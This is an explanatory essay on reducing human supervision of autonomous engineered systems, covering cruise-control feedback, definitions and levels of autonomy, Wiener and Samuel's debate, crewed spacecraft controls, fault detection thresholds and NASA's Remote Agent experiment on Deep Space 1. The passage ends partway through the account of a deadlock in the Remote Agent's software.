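# Reducing human supervision of autonomous engineered systems: specification and safety trade-offs

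## What does it mean for a machine to run without human supervision?

An autonomous engineered system is a machine that works toward a goal people have set for it, without a person directing or correcting it along the way. Airport trains, driverless taxis, spacecraft and aircraft autopilots all fit that description to some degree. The idea is old. Ktesibios built a self-regulating water clock in the 3rd century BC, and the first aircraft autopilot dates from 1912. Engineers have taken people out of the work because machines can respond faster, go where people can't, and keep operators away from hazards.

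The risk of running a machine without human supervision is that nobody may be there to notice when it does the wrong thing. Supervision here means that a person watches a system and can change what it does, and an intervention is a single act of changing it. How far supervision can safely be reduced depends on how well the system handles problems and how well its designers specified in advance what they wanted from it.

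### The control loop

Almost every such system contains a feedback loop, and a car's cruise control has one of the simplest. The car is the plant, the control engineer's word for the physical thing under control. A sensor measures the car's speed. A controller compares that speed with the one the driver set and computes how far to open the throttle. The throttle is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. Anything outside the loop that pushes the speed off its set value, such as a hill or a headwind, is a disturbance. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes a similar loop that keeps a satellite's solar panels facing the sun. When the current from the panels drops, the controller drives a motor to turn them.

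A common rule for cruise control is

u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫ e dt

where e is the set speed minus the actual speed, u is the throttle opening (0 is closed, 1 is full), and k_p and k_i are constants that the designer picks. The k_p term responds to the error at this moment. The k_i term responds to the error that has piled up so far, so the throttle stays open on a long hill even after the car is back at its set speed. Nothing in the rule refers to hills, wind or passengers. It responds to the error whatever the cause, and this is why feedback copes with conditions that the designer never measured. In the simulations in Caltech's *Cruise control*, a teaching page, the heaviest car had three times the mass of the lightest, and one controller still brought every car to its new speed within about five seconds.

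A fault is a defect in a component, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor. A failure is the loss of a function that the system should perform. Faults often cause failures, but either can occur alone. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated cars, includes the case of a car that is driving itself when the glass falls out of its left-hand mirror. This is a fault but not a failure, because the car still drives as before. A broken camera does cause a failure if the system can't find the lane markings without it. A failure can also occur without a fault, as when a car on cruise control can't hold its set speed on a steep enough hill even though every part works.

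### Autonomous at what, and despite what?

Calling a system "autonomous" doesn't specify which goals it can achieve without supervision, or under what conditions. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), by the control theorist Panos Antsaklis, defines autonomy in terms of a set of goals, G, and a set of uncertainties the system may meet, U. A system is autonomous for that pair if it achieves every goal in G, despite every uncertainty in U, without outside intervention. The uncertainties include conditions in the world, such as wind gusts and road slope, and conditions in the machine, such as a cold engine. A goal can include a probability, such as remaining stable with 95% likelihood, so a system can meet the definition without succeeding every time.

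Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which also means little until someone states what is being optimized and under what constraints. The uncertainty U matters as much as the goals G, because without uncertainty a designer could program every action in advance and the system would not need autonomy.

In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulated a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). On a flat road, the throttle needs to be only 17% open. When the road steepens to 4°, the car loses less than 1 metre per second and returns to its set speed within 20 seconds. On a 6° hill, the controller opens the throttle to its limit to hold the speed.

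On a slightly steeper slope, no control rule will help. At that speed, full throttle in fourth gear gives about 2,110 newtons of force in the model, and air drag and rolling friction use up about 360 of them. The remaining 1,750 can balance gravity on slopes up to roughly 6.4°. So if G is "hold 20 metres per second", the same car with the same software is autonomous when U is "slopes up to 4°" but not when U is "slopes up to 8°". A controller that could also shift down to third gear would raise the limit to about 9.6° on the same figures. Antsaklis gives this kind of change, a cruise control that anticipates a hill and shifts gear, as an example of more autonomy.

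Whether a system is autonomous also depends on G. If we add "do not hit the car in front" to G, ordinary cruise control is no longer autonomous even on a flat road, because it cannot detect the car in front.

Whether a system runs without "outside intervention" also depends on where its boundary is drawn. *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited* (Antsaklis, 2011) treats a driver together with the car's control systems as a single autonomous controller, and the control systems without the driver as only semi-autonomous. Similarly, if a driverless taxi contacts a person in an office when it gets stuck, the taxi service is autonomous only if that person counts as part of it, at least for the trips on which the taxi got stuck.

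Can autonomy be a quantity? Antsaklis proposes

L = M_G × M_U

where M_G is a measure of the set of goals, M_U is a measure of the set of uncertainties, and L is the level of autonomy. A second version replaces uncertainty with the amount of intervention the system needs, M_I. Antsaklis assumes that M_I is the inverse of M_U, which gives L = M_G / M_I. A thermostat that senses whether anyone is home therefore scores higher than one that the residents must reset whenever they go out, since both have the goal of comfort at low energy use and the sensing one needs less help.

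That comparison works because the two thermostats share a goal. When the goals differ as well, someone has to decide how many gusts of wind count as much as one failed sensor, and whether keeping to a lane matters more than keeping to a timetable. Antsaklis wants M_G to reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and M_U the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties, but gives no procedure for weighing these factors against one another and concedes that measurement is "non-trivial".

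The paper's worked example suggests that this is an understatement. Antsaklis scores the six SAE driving levels (described below) by assigning the inputs by hand. A Level 4 car gets 80 out of 100 when the uncertainty scores are spaced evenly, but only 5 when the intervention scores are spaced evenly instead. A Level 5 car gets 100 both times. The formula is a useful reminder to state both sets, and it can rank two systems when one handles everything the other does and more, but it is not yet a way to measure autonomy.

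### Four things "less supervision" can mean

Someone who says that a machine needs less supervision may have any of four changes in mind.

The machine may need fewer detailed commands. Baker and colleagues point out that a robotic vacuum cleaner, unlike an ordinary one, is autonomous because nobody has to direct when and where it vacuums. In Antsaklis's example, a spacecraft pilot asks for a satellite repair, and the controller breaks the request into steps such as flying to the satellite and opening the hatch. The pilot's request is a goal specification, an instruction that states the desired result and lets the system work out how to achieve it.

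Running without human supervision may also mean that a machine needs fewer approvals, so it acts without waiting for a person to agree. It may mean that each machine needs fewer people watching it, with perhaps one person for a whole fleet or nobody at all. It may also mean that no human will rescue the machine after a failure, so it has to get itself to safety.

These changes can happen separately. Ordinary cruise control takes one command, a speed, and needs no approvals, but the driver must pay attention the whole time. SAE International describes a traffic-jam feature whose user may stop watching the road but must take over when the car requests it. It also describes a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. A person elsewhere sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. Nobody watches this car continuously or has to rescue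 it, but it cannot continue without approval. By contrast, a space probe working through a fixed list of commands on the far side of Mars has very detailed instructions, but nobody could reach it in time if a valve stuck.

Rescue is the hardest of the four to do without. A designer can remove commands, approvals and watching and still rely on a person to step in when things go wrong. Without that person, the machine has to cope on its own even with failures the designer did not plan for.

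### Levels of automation

Engineers often reduce all this to a single number. The best-known early scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out ten levels in a 1978 MIT report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it acts without approval and decides whether to tell the person. The scale mainly measures how much approval the computer needs, so a system's level doesn't show who steps in when the computer itself breaks.

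The SAE driving levels classify a feature by which parts of the driving it performs and who responds when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Handling a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
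| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

The "conditions" column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A domain might be motorways in fair weather at low speed, or a single military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour. In Antsaklis's terms, the domain is roughly the part of U that lies outside the machine, as written down by the manufacturer, so it does not cover the machine's own faults.

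Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer operate normally because something has failed or it is leaving its domain. At Level 3 the fallback depends on a person. If a radar sensor fails, the car issues a request to intervene, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes over. At Level 4 the car performs the fallback itself. It might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help.

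The parked car has then reached a minimal risk condition, the stable, low-risk state that a fallback aims for. For a car, this means being stopped. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so it needs another safe state, such as a landing. SAE International accepts a stop in the current lane as a minimal risk condition when the circumstances allow nothing better, so the term does not guarantee that the car is out of traffic. If a failure disables the driving system altogether, the car may have only a last-resort function that brakes it to a halt wherever it is. SAE International does not count this function as part of the fallback, because the driving system is no longer working.

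SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine who does the driving with the conditions in which they do it, although the two vary independently. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build, despite the lower number. SAE International therefore treats the levels as names for different divisions of labour and denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. Antsaklis, whose scores climb steadily from one level to the next, assumes the ranking that SAE International rejects.

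The two also differ on the word "autonomous". Ordinary cruise control is autonomous under Antsaklis's definition if G and U are modest enough, but it is Level 0 in the SAE scheme because it does not respond to other vehicles or anything else on the road. SAE International avoids the word entirely, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

The manufacturer assigns an automation level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the person inside. The level does not measure how the car performs, and no test can establish it. It does not change if the feature or the person falls short. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still, by definition, the person expected to take over when the system fails.

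## Why did engineers want machines that handle failures alone, and who objected?

Even a driver who is wide awake may intervene too late to be a useful supervisor. Norbert Wiener based an early warning about self-running machines on this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

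Wiener disputed the assumption that because people build machines, they can always step in and change what a machine does. He accepted that we can probably come to understand any machine we build, given enough time, but he worried that the machine may have finished its work by then. Similarly, a driver with full control of a car may still hit a wall if he sees it and brakes too late.

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument is a comparison of times. A person can prevent a harm only if

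t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm

where the left side is the time the person needs to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do, and do it, and t_harm is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 25 metres away, better brakes won't help.

These times can also be long. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any point in those months, but did not know there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the brain gets no signal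 about the body's position.

An off switch is useless without information about when to press it, and Wiener expected that information to become harder to get. He pointed to an IBM checkers program that scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but not the final weights and could not foresee the program's tactics.

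Wiener concluded that if we cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games because there would not be enough real wars to train it. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country.

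### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out only what people put in. In his view, any intention it seems to have is either the programmer's own or follows from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer wrote.

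Samuel held this view for two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described the later writing as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified.

Samuel's reply answers part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and revived the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind. Someone who believes that machines have no will can reasonably reject both ideas.

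But the bottle factory has no will either. Every intention in the story belongs to the owner, as Samuel says it must, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener had written in a 1949 newspaper draft, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" on people's part. So the two men largely agreed that bad outcomes start with human mistakes. They disagreed about whether people would catch them in time, and Samuel's argument about will doesn't settle that.

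A better reply to Wiener is that designers can change the times. The owner of the bottle factory could shorten t_notice by counting the stock every week, and a designer could lengthen t_harm by capping daily output. Designers can use Wiener's condition to find the machines that need such measures, but it gives no reason to expect disaster from every automatic machine.

### Pilots and automatic spacecraft

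The first crewed spacecraft raised the practical question of how much control the person on board should have if the craft can fly itself.

Soviet engineers designed the Vostok spacecraft to fly automatically. Doctors did not know how weightlessness would affect a person's mind, so for Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961 the engineers locked the manual controls with a three-digit code and put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. A cosmonaut who could open the envelope and enter the code was presumably fit to fly. Colleagues told Gagarin the code before launch, but he did not need it.

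The American Mercury capsule could fly without a pilot, and a chimpanzee rode in it before any astronaut did. The Mercury astronauts were all military test pilots and did not want to be passengers. They pressed for a larger window, a hatch they could open quickly from inside, and a bigger part in flying the craft, and they got much of what they asked for.

The flights that followed gave both sides evidence. In February 1962 a thruster fault upset the automatic system that controlled the direction John Glenn's capsule pointed, and Glenn flew much of the rest of the mission by hand. Three months later Scott Carpenter took over from a faulty automatic system just before re-entry. The braking rockets fired about three seconds late with his capsule pointing about 25° off line, and he landed some 400 kilometres beyond his target. In May 1963 Gordon Cooper lost automatic control altogether, lined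 up his capsule by hand and came down within a few kilometres of the recovery ship.

In March 1965, the automatic orientation system on the Soviet spacecraft Voskhod 2 failed before re-entry. Pavel Belyayev aligned the craft by hand and fired the engine one orbit later than planned. He and Alexei Leonov landed safely in a forest in the Urals, nearly 400 kilometres from the intended landing site.

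These flights make a good case for giving the crew working controls, but they are weaker evidence that people fly better than machines, since two of the three manual re-entries landed hundreds of kilometres off target. The pilots also had time to think while their capsules stayed in orbit, and Belyayev could wait for a full circuit of the Earth, about 90 minutes. An astronaut has much less time when a rocket breaks up during launch, so engineers gave Mercury's Atlas booster an automatic system that could trigger the escape rocket without waiting for him.

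### Doubts from the airline cockpit

Airliners gave researchers many more hours of automatic flight to study. In *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems* (1980), the psychologist Earl Wiener and the engineer Renwick Curry wrote that the question was now whether engineers should automate a cockpit task, not whether they could. They doubted that automating a task always made the whole system safer, and suspected that airliners might already be too automated.

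Critics worried more about automation's effect on crews than about how well the machines flew. An autopilot leaves the crew to watch it, which people do badly for long periods. Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose skill, and crews who hear many false alarms learn to ignore real ones. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light. Nobody noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and about a hundred people died in the crash.

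Wiener and Curry offered guidelines without calling for a halt to automation. They recommended, for example, keeping false alarms rare and giving the crew meaningful work when the automation leaves them little to do. Their complaint applies most directly to systems that do nearly everything but still rely on a person to handle the rest, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined in 1983. Designers could respond by giving tasks back to the crew or by building a machine that can handle failures without human help. A group of control engineers tried the second approach later in the decade.

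### The case for autonomous controllers

*Autonomous Control Systems* (1988), which Antsaklis and Passino wrote with S. J. Wang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave three general reasons for autonomy: to speed up the response, to relieve pilots of mundane tasks, and to protect operators from hazards. A further reason applied to the vehicles they had in mind, which would manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere at hypersonic speed. Nobody can predict the air density there precisely, and an error could throw the vehicle off course and destroy it. A pilot or ground crew might have neither the time nor the radio link to help.

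The controller would therefore have to detect a failure by itself, work out which part had failed, and if necessary design a new control law, or rule, while still flying. An ordinary cruise control always uses the same control law.

In *An Introduction to Autonomous Control Systems* (1990), Antsaklis, Passino and Wang wanted people to keep "ultimate supervisory override control". They thought the controller's activities should be highly visible to the operator and that it should avoid irreversible changes. They proposed a layered design in which lower levels need approval from higher ones for some actions, while the parts that monitor for failures have some freedom to act immediately. They also warned that the gains would be "superficial" if looking after the controller became a burden.

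In 1993 the IEEE Control Systems Society, a professional body for control engineers, asked a task force chaired by Antsaklis to define the field. The resulting report, *Defining Intelligent Control* (1993), covers similar ground but goes further by describing autonomy in *setting* goals as well as achieving them. In his own chapter, Antsaklis credits Norbert Wiener's work on people and machines in one sentence but does not discuss Wiener's warning about purposes.

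In the same chapter, Antsaklis gave what he called the Houston control example. When something unexpected happened on the space shuttle, many engineers on the ground in Houston worked out a solution and sent the crew detailed instructions. Antsaklis asked readers to imagine a long space voyage that had to carry all of those engineers' relevant tools and expertise on board. He offered this as both a goal for the field and a lesson in humility. He thought it possible in the near future to put *some* of that knowledge into the onboard computers and depend less on the ground.

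The shuttle, like the driverless taxi with a helper in an office, was less self-sufficient than it looked. It carried a crew of up to about seven, but it depended on a building full of specialists to survive a surprise, and a machine that replaced only the pilot would still need them.

One of the report's own success stories also relied on a person. NASA-funded researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State built a robot system to assemble trusses in space and tested it by sending commands over a telephone line from Houston. The two lower levels of the system worked as planned, but a person did the job of the top level, which was to organise the task. The team had completed a design for a neural network to do this but never built it.

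Michael Lemmon, another member of the task force, described how such a system could go wrong. Suppose a designer tells a controller that a certain temperature range means "too hot". If the plant later changes so that this range no longer signals trouble, the controller will keep issuing commands that make no sense, because only the designer knew what "too hot" was meant to indicate. This is close to Norbert Wiener's worry about purposes, but Lemmon's remedy was to give the system more autonomy. He proposed letting it revise what its symbols refer to, guided by an internal statement of the objective, which helps only if that objective is right.

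### Testing the argument

Put together, the engineers' case runs roughly as follows.

1. Some failures do their damage before a person can step in, because the machine is fast or far away.
2. Some work is dangerous for the people who do it.
3. Much of the work is tedious, and people have better uses for their time.
4. A machine can detect and correct failures well enough without help.
5. Therefore, engineers should build machines that handle failures without help.

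The conclusion also depends on a premise the engineers left unstated, that the machine has the right goals. If its goals are wrong, handling failures well only makes it better at pursuing them.

Some failures do leave too little time for human help. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues discuss the Cassini spacecraft, which had to fire its main engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn. A radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had shut down partway, a reply from Earth would have taken at least 168 minutes to arrive, by which time the burn was due to be over. Cassini's designers therefore programmed it to switch to a backup engine, restart the sequence and recalculate how much more braking it needed.

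For most of its journey, however, a deep-space craft can respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode. It shuts down everything inessential and can stay healthy for days or weeks while engineers on Earth decide what to do. Safe mode makes t_harm longer than the time the engineers need. Distance therefore justifies autonomy for failures that cannot wait for engineers, such as an engine failure during orbit insertion, but does not settle how to handle the rest.

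Danger is a good reason to take people off the vehicle, but not to stop them from supervising it remotely. The engineers in Houston were in no danger from a fault on the shuttle. Moving people farther away adds communication delay, however, and on a distant enough mission that delay becomes a reason to let the vehicle handle failures alone.

Earl Wiener and Curry's objection applies to the premise that automation spares people tedious work. Automating a routine task reduces tedium only if nobody has to watch the machine, since watching is at least as dull as doing the task. The premise therefore depends on the claim that a machine can handle failures without help.

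That claim was the weakest of the four when the engineers made it. Antsaklis and colleagues wrote in 1990 that there were no systematic methods for modelling, analysing and designing such controllers. These systems mix two kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe how a vehicle moves, while a planner works with symbols such as "open the repair hatch", and engineers had no established way to analyse the two together. Experiments have since provided some evidence in the engineers' favour. In October 1995 Pell's group tested the Remote Agent, a program that ran on a real spacecraft in May 1999, on a simulation of Cassini's arrival at Saturn. The simulated spacecraft reached orbit in the allotted time despite a wide variety of failures. Some of these came from accidental errors in the simulator, and they are the strongest evidence because nobody had prepared the software for them.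 However, the test covered only one scenario, with clear goals.

The engineers relied on the human override to deal with the unstated premise about goals. Antsaklis and Passino wanted a way to interrupt the controller when the objectives change or the controller is failing. This is sensible, but Norbert Wiener's condition applies to the override too. The clearest reason for autonomy is that some failures leave people no time to act, and in those cases people also have no time to override a machine that does the wrong thing. An override can correct a slow mistake, such as the bottle factory's, if somebody is watching the stock, but designers have to prevent fast mistakes by getting the goals right beforehand.

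The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one in the list. A machine should handle failures by itself when they cannot wait for a person. For other failures, the choice depends on how reliable the machine is, what people's time costs, and how much harm a delay would do.

### From maximum to adjustable autonomy

The Remote Agent's developers reached a similar position by working with spacecraft operators. They came from NASA and its contractors, and in 1995 they set out to automate as much of ground control as possible. After the software succeeded in the simulated Saturn arrival, NASA chose it for an experiment on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The developers then had to write real flight software alongside the people who would operate it.

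The operators did not want full autonomy all the time. They wanted to send traditional detailed commands, let the software plan, or do both at once, depending on the situation. They also wanted to be able to force the spacecraft into a stable, predictable state, correct the software when it misjudged a fault, and switch off some of its automatic fault responses while they made repairs.

Pell and colleagues extended the design so that the amount of autonomy depended on how much detail people put in their instructions.

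| What people send | What the spacecraft decides |
|---|---|
| Goals only | The plan and the commands that carry it out |
| Goals and parts of a plan | The rest of the plan and the commands |
| A complete plan | How to carry out each step |
| A list of timed commands | Nothing |

Operators could choose different rows for different activities. They might let the software plan routine navigation but write every command themselves when freeing a stuck solar panel, which might require a fast turn that the software would normally block.

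When a spacecraft has this flexibility to plan for itself, the people on the ground no longer know exactly what it is doing at a given moment. If they change a setting so that turns take longer while the spacecraft is partway through a plan with tightly timed turns, the plan may fail. They can force the spacecraft into a known state first, but that interrupts its scientific work. They can instead offer the change as advice for the software to use when it needs it, but then they have less control. Designers therefore had to plan for human intervention, because a badly timed correction could cause a failure.

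Pell and colleagues also argued that keeping people involved makes autonomy cheaper. Only a few of the faults that could occur on a mission will, and only a few of those need an onboard response. If people can help, designers must prepare the spacecraft for the faults that would destroy it before help arrives. They can then decide case by case which others are worth programming for. In their example of a mission to Pluto, the cruise is repetitive and lasts ten years, so automating it saves a great deal of staff time. The flyby happens once and lasts about a day, so planning it by hand may be cheaper.

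They called this approach variable autonomy, which other engineers often call adjustable autonomy. Their rule was to "minimize the necessity, but maximize the capability, for human interaction". They wrote before launch, and the version built for Deep Space 1 had only some of these features. Their account is therefore better evidence of what operators asked for than of how well variable autonomy works over a long mission.

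The software could also reduce its own autonomy. If it could not find a plan, met a situation its models did not cover, or failed repeatedly while carrying out a plan, it would stop planning and wait for people to help. The developers expected operators to trust it with more as a result. But this approach works only when the spacecraft has time to wait, which it does not have during an orbit insertion.

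## How does a control system recover from a fault by itself?

A spacecraft that cannot wait for help from engineers on the ground must handle a fault itself. It must notice that something is wrong (detection), find the component responsible (isolation), and work out how that component now behaves (identification). It can then keep operating by changing its control law or switching to other components (reconfiguration).

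Ordinary feedback often compensates for small faults. If a car's engine loses a tenth of its power, cruise control opens the throttle further and holds the speed. Stengel (1990), in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control*, calls a system robust if it copes with such a change without altering its own structure or settings, and reconfigurable if it alters either of them. A reconfigurable system also needs some robustness, because it has to keep the plant under control while it determines how to respond.

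Feedback can also hide a fault. The driver sees the right speed on the dial and has no reason to suspect the engine. To find the fault, the system has to compare what the plant is doing with what a healthy plant would do.

### Detecting a fault

Engineers make that comparison with a residual, the measured output minus the output that a model predicts:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the sensor reading and ŷ is the model's prediction. If the model predicts a speed of 20 metres per second for a car at its current throttle setting and the sensor reads 18, the residual is −2. A healthy system's residual stays near zero but is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The designer therefore picks a threshold, and the system raises an alarm only when the residual crosses it.

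Suppose a healthy residual follows N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a certain fault shifts it to N(3,1). The system takes ten independent samples a second and raises an alarm when one exceeds 3. A healthy sample exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and an hour contains 36,000 samples, so the system raises about 49 false alarms an hour. Once the fault occurs, each sample has a 50% chance of exceeding 3, and the alarm comes after 0.2 seconds on average.

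The designer could instead require three exceedances in a row. If p is the chance that one sample exceeds the threshold, the average number of samples before this happens is

(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p))

For a healthy system this comes to about 400 million samples, or one false alarm in 11,000 hours. For a faulty one it is 14 samples, or 1.4 seconds. Raising the threshold would also cut the false alarms, but at a much higher price:

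| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sample above 3 | 49 an hour | 0.2 seconds |
| Three in a row above 3 | 1 in 11,000 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| One sample above 5.85 | 1 in 11,000 hours | 46 seconds |

Whether 1.4 seconds is fast enough depends on the plant. Those 1.4 seconds are part of t_notice in Norbert Wiener's condition, which applies both when a person corrects a machine and when a machine corrects itself.

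The 11,000-hour figure also assumes that the samples are independent, but real disturbances often last longer than a tenth of a second. A half-second gust pushes five samples in the same direction, so three in a row will occur far more often than calculated. Stengel warns that false alarms, which he calls nuisance trips, take working equipment out of service and end missions early.

### Finding the broken part

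The simplest way to isolate a faulty sensor is to carry spares. With two speed sensors, a car's computer can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, so one faulty sensor can't throw the result far off. But each spare is another part that can break, and a single event may damage all the sensors if they sit close together.

A model can act as an extra sensor. Suppose a car measures its speed from its wheels and from satellite navigation, and a model also predicts the speed from the throttle setting. The three comparisons between these speeds point to different faults:

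| Fault | Wheels minus satellite | Wheels minus model | Satellite minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad wheel sensor | Large | Large | Small |
| Bad satellite receiver | Large | Small | Large |
| Weak engine | Small | Large | Large |

However, a hill that the model doesn't include produces the same pattern as a weak engine. Cruise control works without distinguishing the two, because opening the throttle is the right response to both. A diagnosis system has to tell them apart, which no software can do from these three speeds alone, so the car needs another measurement, such as the slope of the road.

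Identification adds the details that a new control law needs. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a jammed aileron or rudder with two numbers, one for whether it is stuck and one for the position it is stuck in. To estimate such numbers, a computer can run many models side by side, one for the healthy plant and one for each possible fault, and pick the one that best predicts the sensor readings. Stengel points out that this takes a lot of computing, because faults that differ in type, size or even starting time may need separate models.

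### Working around it

Near their normal operating point, many plants approximately follow the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the state of the plant (such as its speeds and angles) and u is the list of commands to its actuators. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the input matrix B describes what each actuator does to it. A broken actuator changes B into a new matrix, B_f. To keep the plant moving as before, the controller needs a new set of commands, u_f, with the same effect as the old ones:

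B_f u_f = B u

A control system can recover from an actuator fault by itself only if the surviving actuators can produce the effect of the failed one. If a spacecraft loses the only thruster that pushes it sideways, for example, no combination of the others can replace it.

The remaining actuators may also be too weak. Suppose two thrusters push in the same direction with up to 8 newtons each, and a manoeuvre needs 10. Normally each supplies 5. If one fails, the equation assigns all 10 to the other, which can supply only 8, so the target has to be lowered to 8 newtons. If what matters is the total change in speed, the spacecraft can make up for this by firing for 25% longer. If a deadline rules that out, some other requirement has to be relaxed, and the equation does not determine which.

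A fault can also add unwanted effects. If the two thrusters sit on either side of the spacecraft's centre of mass, firing one alone also makes the craft turn.

Designers can work out new control laws in advance or have the computer work them out after a fault. Storing a law for every foreseeable fault takes a lot of memory and doesn't help with unforeseen ones. Computing a law after the fault can in principle handle an unforeseen fault, but only if the computer finishes in time and has identified B_f correctly.

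### Stopping or carrying on

A machine can often avoid having to diagnose a fault in detail by stopping. A spacecraft in safe mode, for example, needs little information about what has broken because it responds to many different faults in the same way. A fail-operational system, which can finish its task despite a failure, needs a reasonably accurate diagnosis, since a wrong one may lead it to switch off a part that works.

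When a system stops after a fault, recovery can take days. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe went into safe mode after an anomaly on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to recover fully. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that designers traditionally made spacecraft carry on through many faults only in critical periods, such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn, because analysing each fault was so expensive.

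The Remote Agent's developers wanted to make it cheaper for a spacecraft to keep operating after a fault in quieter periods too, by giving it a general model of itself instead of a separate response to each fault. They had three weeks on Deep Space 1 to show that this worked, but the safe-mode episode cut that to one week.

### The Remote Agent in flight

The Remote Agent had three main components. The Planner/Scheduler turned goals into a timetable of activities. The Smart Executive broke each activity into commands and checked that they took effect. It treated a goal as a state to maintain for a period, such as "camera on". Livingstone, the diagnosis program, tracked the condition of the hardware and suggested repairs.

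Livingstone used a version of the residual with words such as "on" and "off" instead of numbers. Other software first converted the sensor readings to these words. When the Executive sent a command, Livingstone used its model to predict the resulting sensor values. If the actual values differed, it searched for the most likely set of component faults consistent with them. In the model, a power switch could be on, off, tripped in either direction, stuck in either position, or "unknown".

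Livingstone then used the same model to find the repair that required the fewest resources, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. If no repair worked, the Executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan from the Planner. Replanning took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's 20-megahertz processor, so it was too slow for urgent faults.

Because a real fault might not occur during the experiment, the team simulated four by feeding the software false sensor readings. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, the laboratory that ran the probe, describes how the software handled each one.

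| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Tried to switch it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the power it was using |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reset the unit |
| Sensor giving a false reading | Diagnosed a bad sensor, not a fault in the device it was measuring |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

Fault isolation only has to be precise enough to determine the right response. In the thruster case, Livingstone inferred from the error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves was stuck closed. It could not determine which, but the same change of thrusters would work for either.

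The four tests showed that model-based diagnosis could run on a real spacecraft's computer and command real hardware. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle unexpected faults, because the team had chosen the faults and rehearsed them on the ground.

### The fault that nobody simulated

The Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realised that it had not told the ion engine to stop firing when it should have. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, traced this to two parts of the Executive that ran in parallel, each of which had ended up waiting for the other. Programmers call this a deadlock. It came about roughly as follows:

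1. One part checked whether the other had sent a new signal, and found none.
2. The signal arrived just after the check.
3. The first part, having already decided to wait, went to sleep until the next signal.
4. The other part could not send another signal until it heard from the first.

The standard remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that nothing else can interrupt. The programmers had left one out, so a signal could arrive between the check and the wait. The gap was so short that the deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of chances.

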